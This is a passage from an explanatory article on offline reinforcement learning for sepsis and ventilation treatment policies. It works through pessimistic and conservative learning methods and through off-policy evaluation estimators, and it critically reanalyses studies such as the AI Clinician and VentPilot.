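Pessimism deals with the four lucky patients by subtracting a penalty that is larger when there are fewer records. A simple penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. With n patients, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on a survival rate is

observed rate − √( ln(20) / 2n )

The lower bound is 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 for treatment A and 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 for treatment B, so a learner that ranks treatments by their lower bounds chooses A.

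Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to a series of decisions. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, and at each step h it computes

Q(s, a) = (estimated reward + estimated value of the next state) − Γ_h(s, a)

where Γ_h is the penalty. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a learner that can explore usually does the opposite and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it will try unfamiliar actions. Jin and colleagues require penalties large enough that, with high probability, every estimation error is smaller than its penalty, for all states, treatments and steps at once. They then prove that

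(value of the best policy) − (value of the learned policy) ≤ 2 × (the expected sum of Γ_h along the best policy's path)

For a single decision, the chosen treatment's true value is at most twice the penalty below the best treatment's. The chosen treatment's true value is at least its lower estimate, and the learner picks the treatment with the highest lower estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best treatment's. The best treatment's lower estimate is at most twice the penalty below its true value.

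The bound depends only on the best treatment's penalty. In the example, with 25 treatments and intervals wide enough to hold for all of them at once, A's penalty is about 0.06. If A is the best treatment, the learner loses at most 12 percentage points of survival, however little data the records contain on the other 24. If B is the best, its penalty is 0.93 and the bound exceeds 100 points, so it gives no guarantee.

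The *coverage condition* requires the records to contain enough examples of the states and treatments that the best policy would produce. Jin and colleagues show that, when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, good coverage makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of trajectories. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

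The condition is hard to meet for sepsis because the penalties add up over time. With the simple intervals used here, guaranteeing a loss of no more than ten percentage points over 20 steps would require about 550,000 patients who received the best treatment in each state along the best path. The MIMIC-III sepsis cohort has 19,611 patients in total. Sharper intervals would lower the requirement, and a policy may do far better than its guarantee, but the theorem alone gives little assurance about a policy learned from so few patients.

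### When more data makes the answer worse

The theorem also assumes what Jin and colleagues call *compliance*, meaning that, given the state and the treatment, the probabilities of the reward and the next state don't depend on how the treatment was chosen. Confounding by indication breaks this assumption.

Suppose the state mixes equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients, and nobody recorded which were which. Treatment A saves 90 percent of the mild patients and 50 percent of the severe ones, or 70 percent overall. Treatment B is worse for both groups, saving 80 percent and 40 percent, so it would save 60 percent if everyone received it. Doctors gave A to both groups equally, but gave B only to mild patients. The lower estimate for A is 0.66, as before.

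| Patients given B | Survivors | Lower estimate for B | Cautious learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.39 | A |
| 100 | 80 | 0.68 | B |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.76 | B |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.79 | B |

With four patients, the learner correctly avoids B because there is too little evidence for it. With 100, it switches to B, the worse treatment, and further data reinforces the error. The interval narrows around 80 percent, which is correct for the patients who received B but 20 points too high for the mixed group that the policy would treat. This kind of pessimism accounts for small samples but not for patient differences missing from the records.

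### Batch-constrained Q-learning

Penalties like Jin and colleagues' are hard to calculate for a neural network, so most applied work uses simpler forms of caution. One is to leave out treatments that clinicians did not give. The *batch-constrained* method (BCQ) of Fujimoto and colleagues changes the target to

r + γ × (the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over treatments a′ that the data contain for s′)

If the environment involves no chance and the data consist of complete trajectories, this method finds the best policy that stays within the data, which does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. The guarantee depends on the absence of chance, which makes one example enough to show what an action does. But patients in the same recorded state may live or die after the same treatment, and the formula above would still choose B because of its four survivors.

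The version for neural networks is stricter. A second network learns to propose actions similar to those in the data. The algorithm may adjust these proposals slightly, then picks the one with the highest value. The method imitates the data if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. On the robot tasks, BCQ always matched or beat the policy that had collected the data.

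*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for a fixed list of actions, which suits the 25 sepsis treatments. It excludes any treatment whose estimated frequency is below a chosen fraction of the most common treatment's frequency. B made up 0.4 percent of treatments in the example, so a cut-off of one tenth would exclude it.

### Conservative Q-learning

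Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep every treatment available but lower the values of those with little support. The most widely used form of conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the network to minimise

α × average of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded treatment) ] + ½ × average of [ Q(s, recorded treatment) − target ]²

The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the added term lowers high values and raises the values of treatments that clinicians gave. α controls the strength of this effect.

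A simpler version, which Kumar and colleagues also analyse, shows the size of the effect. If the algorithm keeps a separate value for every state and treatment, each update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × [ (policy's probability of choosing a) / (clinicians' share of a) − 1 ]

In the example, clinicians gave B to 4 of 1,004 patients. For a policy that always chooses B, the bracket is 251 − 1 = 250. An α of 0.002 then lowers B's value from 1.00 to 0.50, well below A's. A policy that always chooses A receives almost no penalty.

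Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the average estimated Q-value of the policy's choices is, with high probability, no higher than their true average value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, especially for treatments that clinicians often gave. They also assume, for simplicity, that the data contain every treatment in every recorded state, which is far from true of sepsis records.

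The penalty depends on how B's share compares with other treatments', not on how many patients received it. If 400 of 100,400 patients had received B, the bracket would still be 250, although 400 patients are much better evidence than four. With more data, a smaller α is enough for the guarantee, but the researcher has to lower it.

### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking the network about unrecorded treatments at all. Their method (IQL) replaces the maximum with a separate estimate V(s) of how well a patient in state s can do with the better of the recorded treatments. It fits V by minimising

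| τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)] | × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

over recorded treatments, where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.5, V is the ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to treatments with above-average values, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded treatment. The target for Q then becomes r + γV(s′). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a setting that balances use of the best recorded actions against the noise in a limited sample.

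In the example, V is 0.703 when τ is 0.7 and 0.710 when τ is 0.9, so the four patients who received B hardly affect earlier decisions. When τ is 0.999, V rises to 0.94 and most of the original error returns.

Kostrikov and colleagues estimate Q and V separately to avoid mistaking a single patient's chance recovery for proof of a good treatment. Q averages over the different outcomes of one treatment, and V then gives more weight to the better treatments. But averaging cannot correct Q when all the patients who received a treatment were lucky.

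The final policy imitates the recorded treatments, giving each a weight of exp(b × (Q − V)). Increasing b moves the policy away from clinicians' habits and toward treatments with high Q. In the example, with τ at 0.9, the policy gives B to about 1 percent of patients when b is 3 and to 62 percent when b is 20. A policy that avoids unrecorded treatments can therefore still rely on rare ones.

### Explicit safety limits

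All these methods infer what is acceptable from what clinicians did, but some dangers are known in advance. Constrained offline learning looks for a policy that maximises expected reward on condition that

expected total cost of type j ≤ limit j, for every j

A safety rule could assign one point for each four-hour step in which a patient's blood oxygen is too low, and limit the average number of points per patient. That average can hide serious harm. An average of 0.1 could mean that one patient in ten is short of oxygen for four hours, or that one in a hundred is short of it for 40 hours, which is much more likely to be fatal.

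A filter is stricter because it checks every recommendation. The algorithm chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value among those the rules permit for that patient. Nambiar and colleagues used such a filter for diabetes, with rules such as not starting patients over 70 on a sulphonylurea, a drug that lowers blood sugar.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) combine constraints during learning with a filter afterwards. They tested this method in the ICU-Sepsis simulator with four rules based on the 2021 sepsis guidelines. With constrained learning alone, the policy still violated the rules 22.88 percent of the time. The filter reduced this to 0.41 percent by changing about 21 percent of the decisions.

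Zhang and Mi also report 78.4 percent survival for the learned policy, but this figure is hard to interpret. Alif and colleagues found that in the same simulator, survival is 78.0 percent for a policy that picks treatments at random and 78.2 percent for the clinicians' policy. These rates are so close because the simulator models a rarely recorded treatment as the average of the common treatments in the same state. If the simulator instead made rare treatments always fatal, survival would be 0.8 percent for random choice and 41.6 percent for the clinicians' policy.

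Another approach estimates harm separately from benefit. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) does this for drugs that treat infections but can damage the kidneys. The system warns against a drug when the estimated risk is too high. It scores 0.923 out of 1 for ranking patients by their risk of dialysis. This shows that it can identify patients likely to need dialysis, but not that withholding the drug would prevent the need for dialysis.

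### Keeping patients in familiar states

A policy that uses only common treatments can still lead a patient into a state that is rare in the records. A large dose of fluid may be common at any one step, but few patients may have received it five times in a row, so the Q-values for the resulting states would be little more than guesses. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) addresses this with OGSRL, a method that limits both the treatments a policy chooses and the states it is expected to produce.

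The method first estimates how densely past cases surround each combination of state and treatment, and labels sparse regions as outside the data. It then builds a model that predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases. Finally, it trains a policy on patients simulated by this model, subject to the condition

expected sum of γ^h × (1 if step h is outside the data, otherwise 0) ≤ a chosen limit

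Other constraints are that blood oxygen should stay at or above 92 percent and urine output at or above 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They described patients by 13 features and let the policy choose any dose of fluid and vasopressor instead of limiting it to 25 combinations. The reward was the inverse of the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, so it was higher when a patient's organs were healthier. Estimated mortality was 1.38 percent under OGSRL and 6.32 percent under clinicians' care, and OGSRL's total reward was 51 percent higher.

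The limit on unfamiliar states raised this algorithm's average reward from 7.7 to 111, compared with 73.5 for clinicians. Without the limit, the policy almost never chose a dose close to the clinicians'. For conservative Q-learning, the limit raised agreement with clinicians from 79 to 91 percent, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.86 to 5.53 percent.

The 78 percent fall in mortality is an estimate from records, and no patient received the policy's treatment. Yan and colleagues started with real patients' states, let the policy choose treatments, and used a nearest-neighbour model to predict what would happen next. Mortality was the share of these simulated patients who reached a death state. The policy had trained on the same kind of model, so if it benefited from the model's errors in training, it could benefit from them again in the test. Confounding in the records also carries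 over into the predictions. If doctors gave a low dose mainly to patients who were less ill than their records suggest, the model will predict a good outcome after a low dose. The theoretical guarantees don't confirm the estimate either, because they apply to a more tractable way of marking the edge of the data than the experiments used.

### Penalising distance from past cases

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, from February 2026, proposes a cheaper form of caution called Geometric Pessimism. It adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning by changing the reward to

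r − λ × max(0, U(s, a))

U measures how far a recorded case is from its ten nearest neighbours in the data, after rescaling. The 30 percent of cases with the closest neighbours get no penalty, and λ increases with distance, so the most isolated cases get the largest penalties. The method calculates all the penalties once, before training, and then runs as fast as ordinary implicit Q-learning.

The paper proves that a large enough distance penalty keeps the estimate below the true value if values change no faster than a known rate between neighbouring cases. Safe exploration methods make the same kind of assumption, which is hard to meet in intensive care.

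| Measure on the MIMIC-III sepsis records | Implicit Q-learning | With the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average Q-value of the policy's choice minus that of the clinician's | −0.0169 | +0.0138 |

The positive figure in the last row means only that the new policy tends to choose treatments that its own learned estimates favour, because the Q-values come from those estimates. It doesn't show that the policy improves on clinicians. Agreement in the last few steps is ambiguous too, because for patients who died, the final treatments may reflect a decision to withdraw care. The paper's stronger evidence comes from a simulated hopping robot, because the researcher could run each policy and measure the result. In that test, the penalty raised the score from 80 to 99, where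 100 is expert performance.

### The cost of caution

A policy that stays close to current practice also repeats its faults. In the diabetes records, doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2 percent of visits where blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that some of this may be inertia, caused for example by short consultations or a lack of expertise. Leaving treatment unchanged can also be right, for instance if the patient prefers it. An algorithm that penalises departures from practice cannot distinguish such cases from inertia.

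| Source of advice | Stronger treatment when blood sugar is above target | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40.3% | – |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 1.0 | 37.8% | 62.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning, α = 0.1 | 57.5% | 50.7% |
| Conservative Q-learning with resampled records | 76.1% | 41.3% |
| Standard Q-learning network | 97.5% | 1.5% |

With α at 1.0, the algorithm recommended stronger treatment slightly less often than the doctors did. This changed when the researchers made the policy less cautious, either by lowering α or by resampling the data, which meant repeating records of rare treatments and removing some records of common ones. Both less cautious policies scored higher in off-policy evaluation, but that method is least reliable for policies that depart from doctors' practice as these do.

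Resampling weakens the penalty where there is the least evidence, because repeating a record makes a treatment more common in the data without adding information about it. The rarest treatment accounted for 0.01 percent of visits, or about 130, and the most aggressive version of resampling increased the frequency of some treatments by a factor of up to 776.

Caution also works badly when much of the recorded behaviour is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random behaviour in data from two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour grew.

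Benchmarks can completely hide that a cautious policy has missed a better treatment. Alif and colleagues prove that in a simulator like ICU-Sepsis, restricting a policy to well-recorded treatments never lowers the best achievable score, whatever the rare treatments would do for real patients. This is because a rare treatment that the simulator models as the average of the common ones, or as always fatal, can never be better than the best common one.

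*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that pessimistic policies avoid options with little data, even though these may be good. Suppose treatment B saves 90 percent of patients and there is no confounding. The cautious learner still chooses A, which saves 70 percent, because only four patients have received B. About 27 patients with 90 percent survival would be enough to raise B's lower estimate above A's. An offline learner cannot collect more data, and if a hospital follows its advice, doctors will give B even less often.

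## Estimating how an untried treatment policy would perform

Before a hospital tries a learned policy on anyone, it needs to estimate how many patients would survive under it. The records only show what happened when clinicians chose the treatments. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate survival under the new policy, either by giving more weight to patients whose care resembled what the policy would choose, or by training a model to predict outcomes under the policy. Some methods do both.

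### Reweighting past patients

Suppose clinicians gave 800 similar patients a low dose, and 560 survived. They gave another 200 a high dose, and 160 survived. A new policy would give the high dose to 80 percent of such patients. *Importance sampling* weights each patient by

(policy's probability of the treatment the patient received) / (clinicians' probability of it)

Each high-dose patient then counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each low-dose patient 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. The estimated survival rate is (160 × 4 + 560 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 78 percent, compared with 72 percent under the clinicians.

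Over a series of decisions the ratios multiply. If π is the new policy and β is the behaviour policy, the weight of patient i is

wᵢ = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)]

and the estimate from n patients with total rewards G₁ to Gₙ is

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes this estimate as unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many datasets. It needs no model of how the illness develops, but it does require that clinicians sometimes gave each treatment the policy would give in the same state. The probabilities in β must also be correct, and analysts have to estimate them because hospitals don't record how likely doctors were to choose each dose.

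Finally, the records must include every confounding factor, a condition that *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers unlikely to hold for sepsis in MIMIC-III. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, importance sampling would lead to the same error as the cautious learner's, estimating 80 percent survival instead of 60 for a policy of always giving B.

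### One matching patient in a million

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always give the same treatment in the same state. A patient's weight then drops to zero as soon as the doctor gives a different treatment from the policy's, so only patients whose whole trajectory matches the policy contribute to the estimate. If doctors and the policy agree half the time at each of 20 steps, the probability of a full match is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

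| Agreement at each step | Trajectories that match throughout | Expected matches among 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 16 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 231 |
| 90% | 12% | 2,432 |

At 50 percent agreement, there is about a 98 percent chance that none of 20,000 patients match, which makes the estimate zero. If one patient matches and survives, their weight is about a million, and the estimate is over 5,200 on a scale with a maximum of 100. The method is right on average only because rare, extremely high estimates offset the many zeros.

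*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The estimate now always falls within the range of outcomes that patients had. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the data grow. With only one patient in the data, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals that patient's outcome, whatever the policy recommends.

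The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal. For a deterministic policy with 16 equally weighted matches and 19,984 weights of zero, it is 16. It can be very small even when no weight is zero. If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 999 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

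Even small disagreements between a policy and the doctors who treated the patients can sharply reduce the effective sample size. Suppose doctors split evenly between two treatments, while a policy chooses the first 75 percent of the time. After 20 such decisions, 500 patients give an effective sample size of about six. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network only to imitate clinicians. On 500 test patients, the network's effective sample size was 2.46.

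The patients who remain are also unusual because short trajectories are more likely to match the policy throughout. Suppose 10,000 patients have three recorded steps and 10,000 have 20, again with 50 percent agreement at each step. About 1,250 of the short trajectories match throughout, and almost certainly none of the long ones do. The weighted estimate then describes only patients who quickly left intensive care or died, and omits those who needed days of difficult decisions.

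### Predicting outcomes step by step

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It resembles Q-learning, but it calculates the value of a given policy instead of searching for the best one. The target for each recorded step is therefore

r + γ × Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum over all treatments a′ replaces the maximum in Q-learning. The analyst fits a model to these targets, recalculates the targets with the new model and repeats until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the patients' first states s₀.

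This makes much better use of the records. In the example with 20,000 patients and 20 steps, about 200,000 decisions match the policy even though no whole trajectory does. If one patient's treatment matched the policy in the morning and another's matched it in the afternoon, the method can join those two parts of their records, provided both patients were in the same state at noon.

Joining them is valid only if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the state omits how much fluid patients received in the morning, the model will assign a patient who has already had two litres the average expected outcome of patients who mostly had none. The model must also be able to represent the true values, and the records must cover the states and treatments that the policy would produce. Hidden confounding biases the result just as it does in importance sampling. Where coverage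 is poor, the model extrapolates, and it may do so smoothly enough to give a narrow, misleading confidence interval.

Missing outcomes can also bias the estimate. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, point out that patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip health questionnaires. If 60 patients do well and all answer, while 40 do badly and half of them answer, the recorded success rate is 75 percent instead of 60. Fitted Q-evaluation and importance sampling both use the recorded outcomes without correcting for this bias. Wei and colleagues instead infer the missing outcomes from the patient's next recorded state.

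Their guarantee still needs strong overlap between the two policies. The largest ratio of the new policy's treatment probabilities to the clinicians' must approach 1 quickly during the stay, so that differences do not compound. A sepsis policy that keeps departing from normal practice on the third day would not meet that condition.

### Correcting the predictions with real outcomes

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a model's prediction and corrects it with recorded outcomes. For a single decision, each patient contributes

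V̂(s) + [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × (r − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the model's prediction for the treatment the patient received and V̂ is its average prediction for the treatments the new policy would choose. In the dosing example, suppose the model correctly predicts 70 percent survival for the low dose but wrongly predicts 90 percent for the high dose, where the true figure is 80. It then gives the policy 86 percent survival. The 200 high-dose patients did 10 points worse than predicted, each has a weight of 4, and they make up a fifth of the sample. The correction is −0.10 × 4 × 0.2 = −8 points, which brings the estimate back to 78 percent.

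The doubly robust estimate also stays correct when the model is right but the clinicians' probabilities are wrong. Suppose the analyst thinks that clinicians gave the high dose 40 percent of the time, when they really gave it 20 percent. Importance sampling would then estimate 51 percent survival. The doubly robust estimate would stay at 78 percent, because the model's prediction errors average zero for each dose and still do after being multiplied by the wrong weights. So, given enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. It still requires overlap, and hidden confounding can bias it even when both are right.

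For a series of decisions, the calculation runs backwards from the last step:

V_DR(t) = V̂(s_t) + [π(a_t|s_t) / β(a_t|s_t)] × (r_t + γV_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Yu and Huang note that the corrections are small if the predictions are good, which makes the estimate less variable than importance sampling. Poor predictions lead to large corrections, and the corrections for later steps are also multiplied by all the earlier ratios, so the effective sample size is small again.

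### The AI Clinician

Most later sepsis work starts from the 2018 AI Clinician study, whose main estimate comes from weighted importance sampling. Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, from a research database run by Philips. For each patient, they used 48 variables covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps.

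A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' condition at each step into 750 states. The researchers counted how often each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor led from one state to another. They ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, which limited the policy to treatments that clinicians gave reasonably often. The reward was 100 points for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99. They used the counts and rewards to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

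They repeated this 500 times with different random samples of 80 percent of the MIMIC-III data, and used the remaining 20 percent to compare the resulting policies. They chose the policy with the highest 95 percent lower bound on its estimated value. Choosing the best of 500 tends to favor a policy that scored well partly by chance, so testing it on patients from other hospitals was an important check. The database for those patients did not record 90-day survival, so they used survival to hospital discharge instead.

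In the test, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. It would have given vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the clinicians.

Because the policy was deterministic, almost every patient would have had a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore evaluated a softened version that gave the recommended treatment 99 percent of the time and split the other 1 percent among the alternatives. This removes the zeros but adds little information. If doctors give the recommended treatment half the time and one particular alternative a fifth of the time, each use of that alternative still makes a patient's weight about 950 times smaller than a match would, so the few patients whose treatment departed least from the recommendations dominate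 the result.

The reported values look as if this happened. In the test hospitals, 16.4 percent of patients died, which would give the clinicians about 67 points without discounting. Discounting lowers this to roughly the 57 that Komorowski and colleagues report. With the same discounting, a policy under which nobody died would score about 85, and the AI Clinician scored 84.5. If that estimate were right, changing fluid and vasopressor doses would prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis in intensive care.

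A check on laboratory results also hints that the estimate depended on very few patients. The records list each result at the time staff took the sample, so the algorithm could use some results before the doctors had them. When the researchers delayed the slower tests by four hours, the estimate hardly changed. Its median and lower quartile were both 85.1, and its upper quartile was 86.0. A single survivor with 17 recorded steps scores 100 × 0.99¹⁶ = 85.1, and one with 16 steps scores 86.0. Estimates would match such values if one surviving patient, or a handful, held nearly all the weight in each resampling of the data. The published figures closely fit this explanation but don't prove it.

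Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals may be biased. They also varied the estimate of how clinicians behave while keeping the policy fixed. The policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4 percent of these versions, so the policy's advantage was not clear in about a third of them.

The article calls for prospective trials, and other researchers later found faults in the policy when they reanalysed it. Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, was less careful than the article and said the findings showed that the system "made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors".

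### How agreement can favour a useless policy

Komorowski and colleagues also report a concordance analysis, which compares patients whose care happened to match the policy's recommendations with patients whose care did not. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended dose 58 percent of the time, and fluid doses 36 percent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched, and it rose steadily as the actual dose moved further above or below the recommended dose.

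Even a harmful policy can produce this pattern, which looks like strong evidence because epidemiologists look for a steady relationship between dose and effect. One example is a policy that never gives vasopressors, in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients for whom vasopressors save lives.

| Patients | Vasopressor given | Gap between care and advice | Deaths under usual care | Deaths if doctors followed the advice |
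|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 mildly ill | none | none | 35 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| 200 moderately ill | low dose | small | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| 100 severely ill | high dose | large | 50 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
| All 1,000 | | | 125 | 205 |

Mortality is lowest where care matches the advice and rises with the size of the gap, even though following the advice would cause 80 more deaths. This happens because the gap reflects how ill the patients were. Such a policy, which withholds vasopressors from everyone, would also agree with doctors more often than the AI Clinician did, because patients in the test hospitals went without vasopressors 83 percent of the time. The AI Clinician may be far better than this policy, but the pattern in its concordance analysis is not evidence of that.

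Adjusting for recorded severity removes only part of the problem. For vasopressors, one large gap is that the records don't label a change in the goal of care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often stop these drugs because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered. It cites studies in which between 0 and 84 percent of intensive-care deaths followed withdrawal of life support.

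When a patient dies after the family and doctors have decided to stop vasopressors, the analysis counts the death as evidence for a policy that recommends continuing them. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude these patients by leaving out anyone who had received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the recorded period and died within the next 24 hours. But this rule keeps patients who stopped the drug and survived, which makes stopping it look safer than it was.

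### VentPilot

Researchers still use concordance analysis for new systems such as VentPilot, which recommends settings for mechanical ventilators. VentPilot uses offline reinforcement learning and takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and two American universities presented it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026.

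Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, discusses VentPilot's results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). VentPilot's developers built the system using 3,002 adults. They then compared patients whose care was closer to its advice with patients whose care was less close, weighting them to make the groups more alike. The outcome was ventilator-free days, which are higher for patients who survive and come off the ventilator early. Closer agreement was associated with 5.0 more such days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

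The result appeared in two countries, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is much weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors everywhere find some patients easier to ventilate than others. Bihorac suggests that agreement may be more common in patients whose illness was easier to manage.

The effect could be as large as the one in Seoul. Suppose easy patients average 20 ventilator-free days and difficult ones average five, whatever settings the doctor chooses. If two thirds of the close-agreement group are easy patients and one third of the other group are, the groups average 15 and 10 days, a difference of 5.0 days even though the advice had no effect. VentPilot's weighting would have reduced this imbalance to the extent that the records show which patients were easy.

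The VentPilot team also used fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured the system over the clinicians. This result uses the study's own reward scale and is separate from the estimate of extra days. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021) reports a similar result for an earlier ventilator policy, VentAI, with an estimated return of 83.3, compared with 51.1 for standard care. Both methods assume that the record contains the reasons for the doctors' choices, so two favourable results are less reassuring than they would be if the methods relied on different assumptions. The VentPilot team calls for clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact.

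### When estimators disagree

Running several estimators on the same policy can at least reveal when one of them has failed. *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms changed with the performance measure and with how researchers set up the problem. Choosing treatments at random sometimes scored higher than a learned policy.

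Even simple policies can be hard to rank. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it. Each policy's estimated value derives from the SOFA organ-failure score, so lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Another, which allows for treatments that the data do not record, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals far apart. The choice of estimator would therefore determine whether an analyst reported no clear difference or recommended fluid for everyone.

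*EHR-MPC* (2026) reports weighted importance sampling estimates mainly for comparison with older work. It also tests its policy on patients simulated by a model learned from records.

Pei and colleagues describe these difficulties most completely, in a study of treatment advice from a language model. Such advice is normally free text, which off-policy evaluation can't use because its formulas require a probability for every treatment. Pei and colleagues trained their model on clinicians' decisions and restricted its output to valid dose levels, which gives an exact probability for each of the 25 treatments.

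Their system then draws eight proposals from the language model. A separate network, trained on outcomes in much the same way as implicit Q-learning, picks the one with the highest estimated value, with a preference for proposals on which its two internal estimates agree. The chance that it picks treatment a is

F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

where F(a) is the probability that one proposal ranks no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the probability that it ranks lower. If the language model proposes the top-ranked treatment 20 percent of the time, the system picks it 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83 percent of the time. A treatment that the language model never proposes has no chance. Another language model writes an explanation after the choice, so a persuasive text cannot change the treatment.

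Pei and colleagues tested the system on 500 MIMIC-III patients, with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model, one proposal | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| Language model, best of eight proposals | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Q-network modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 |

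The full system beat the clinicians on both measures. Its doubly robust advantage was 0.214, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Taken literally, this would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, but Pei and colleagues say their estimates do not represent changes in mortality.

The other rows give reason to put little trust in the favourable doubly robust estimate for the full system. The estimate for random treatment is −1.498, although no policy can have a true value below −1. The Q-network scores far worse than the clinicians on one measure and better on the other. A language model trained to imitate clinicians should score about as well as they do, and it does in fitted Q-evaluation, but its doubly robust estimate is much lower. The doubly robust method therefore fails badly even on a policy whose value is roughly known.

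The full system's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The researchers had limited each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, which affected 47 percent of the steps. The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from training the models. The two estimates are also not independent, because the doubly robust one starts from the same predictions as fitted Q-evaluation. Small effective sample sizes also occur in work without language models. Pei and colleagues cite an earlier sepsis study with an effective sample size of 3.33 among 2,531 admissions.

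They handled this differently at a second hospital, Peking University Third Hospital. They had 571 patients there and evaluated only the vasopressor dose. Before the evaluation, they blended each policy with the local clinicians' behaviour so that no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size in validation data stayed at or above 10 percent of patients. These estimates are based on far more patients, and the advantage over clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

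But the blended policy is closer to ordinary care than the policy the researchers set out to test. Random treatment, blended with the clinicians' behaviour in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as the clinicians, probably because their behaviour made up so much of the blend.

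## Reanalyses that found errors in learned treatment policies

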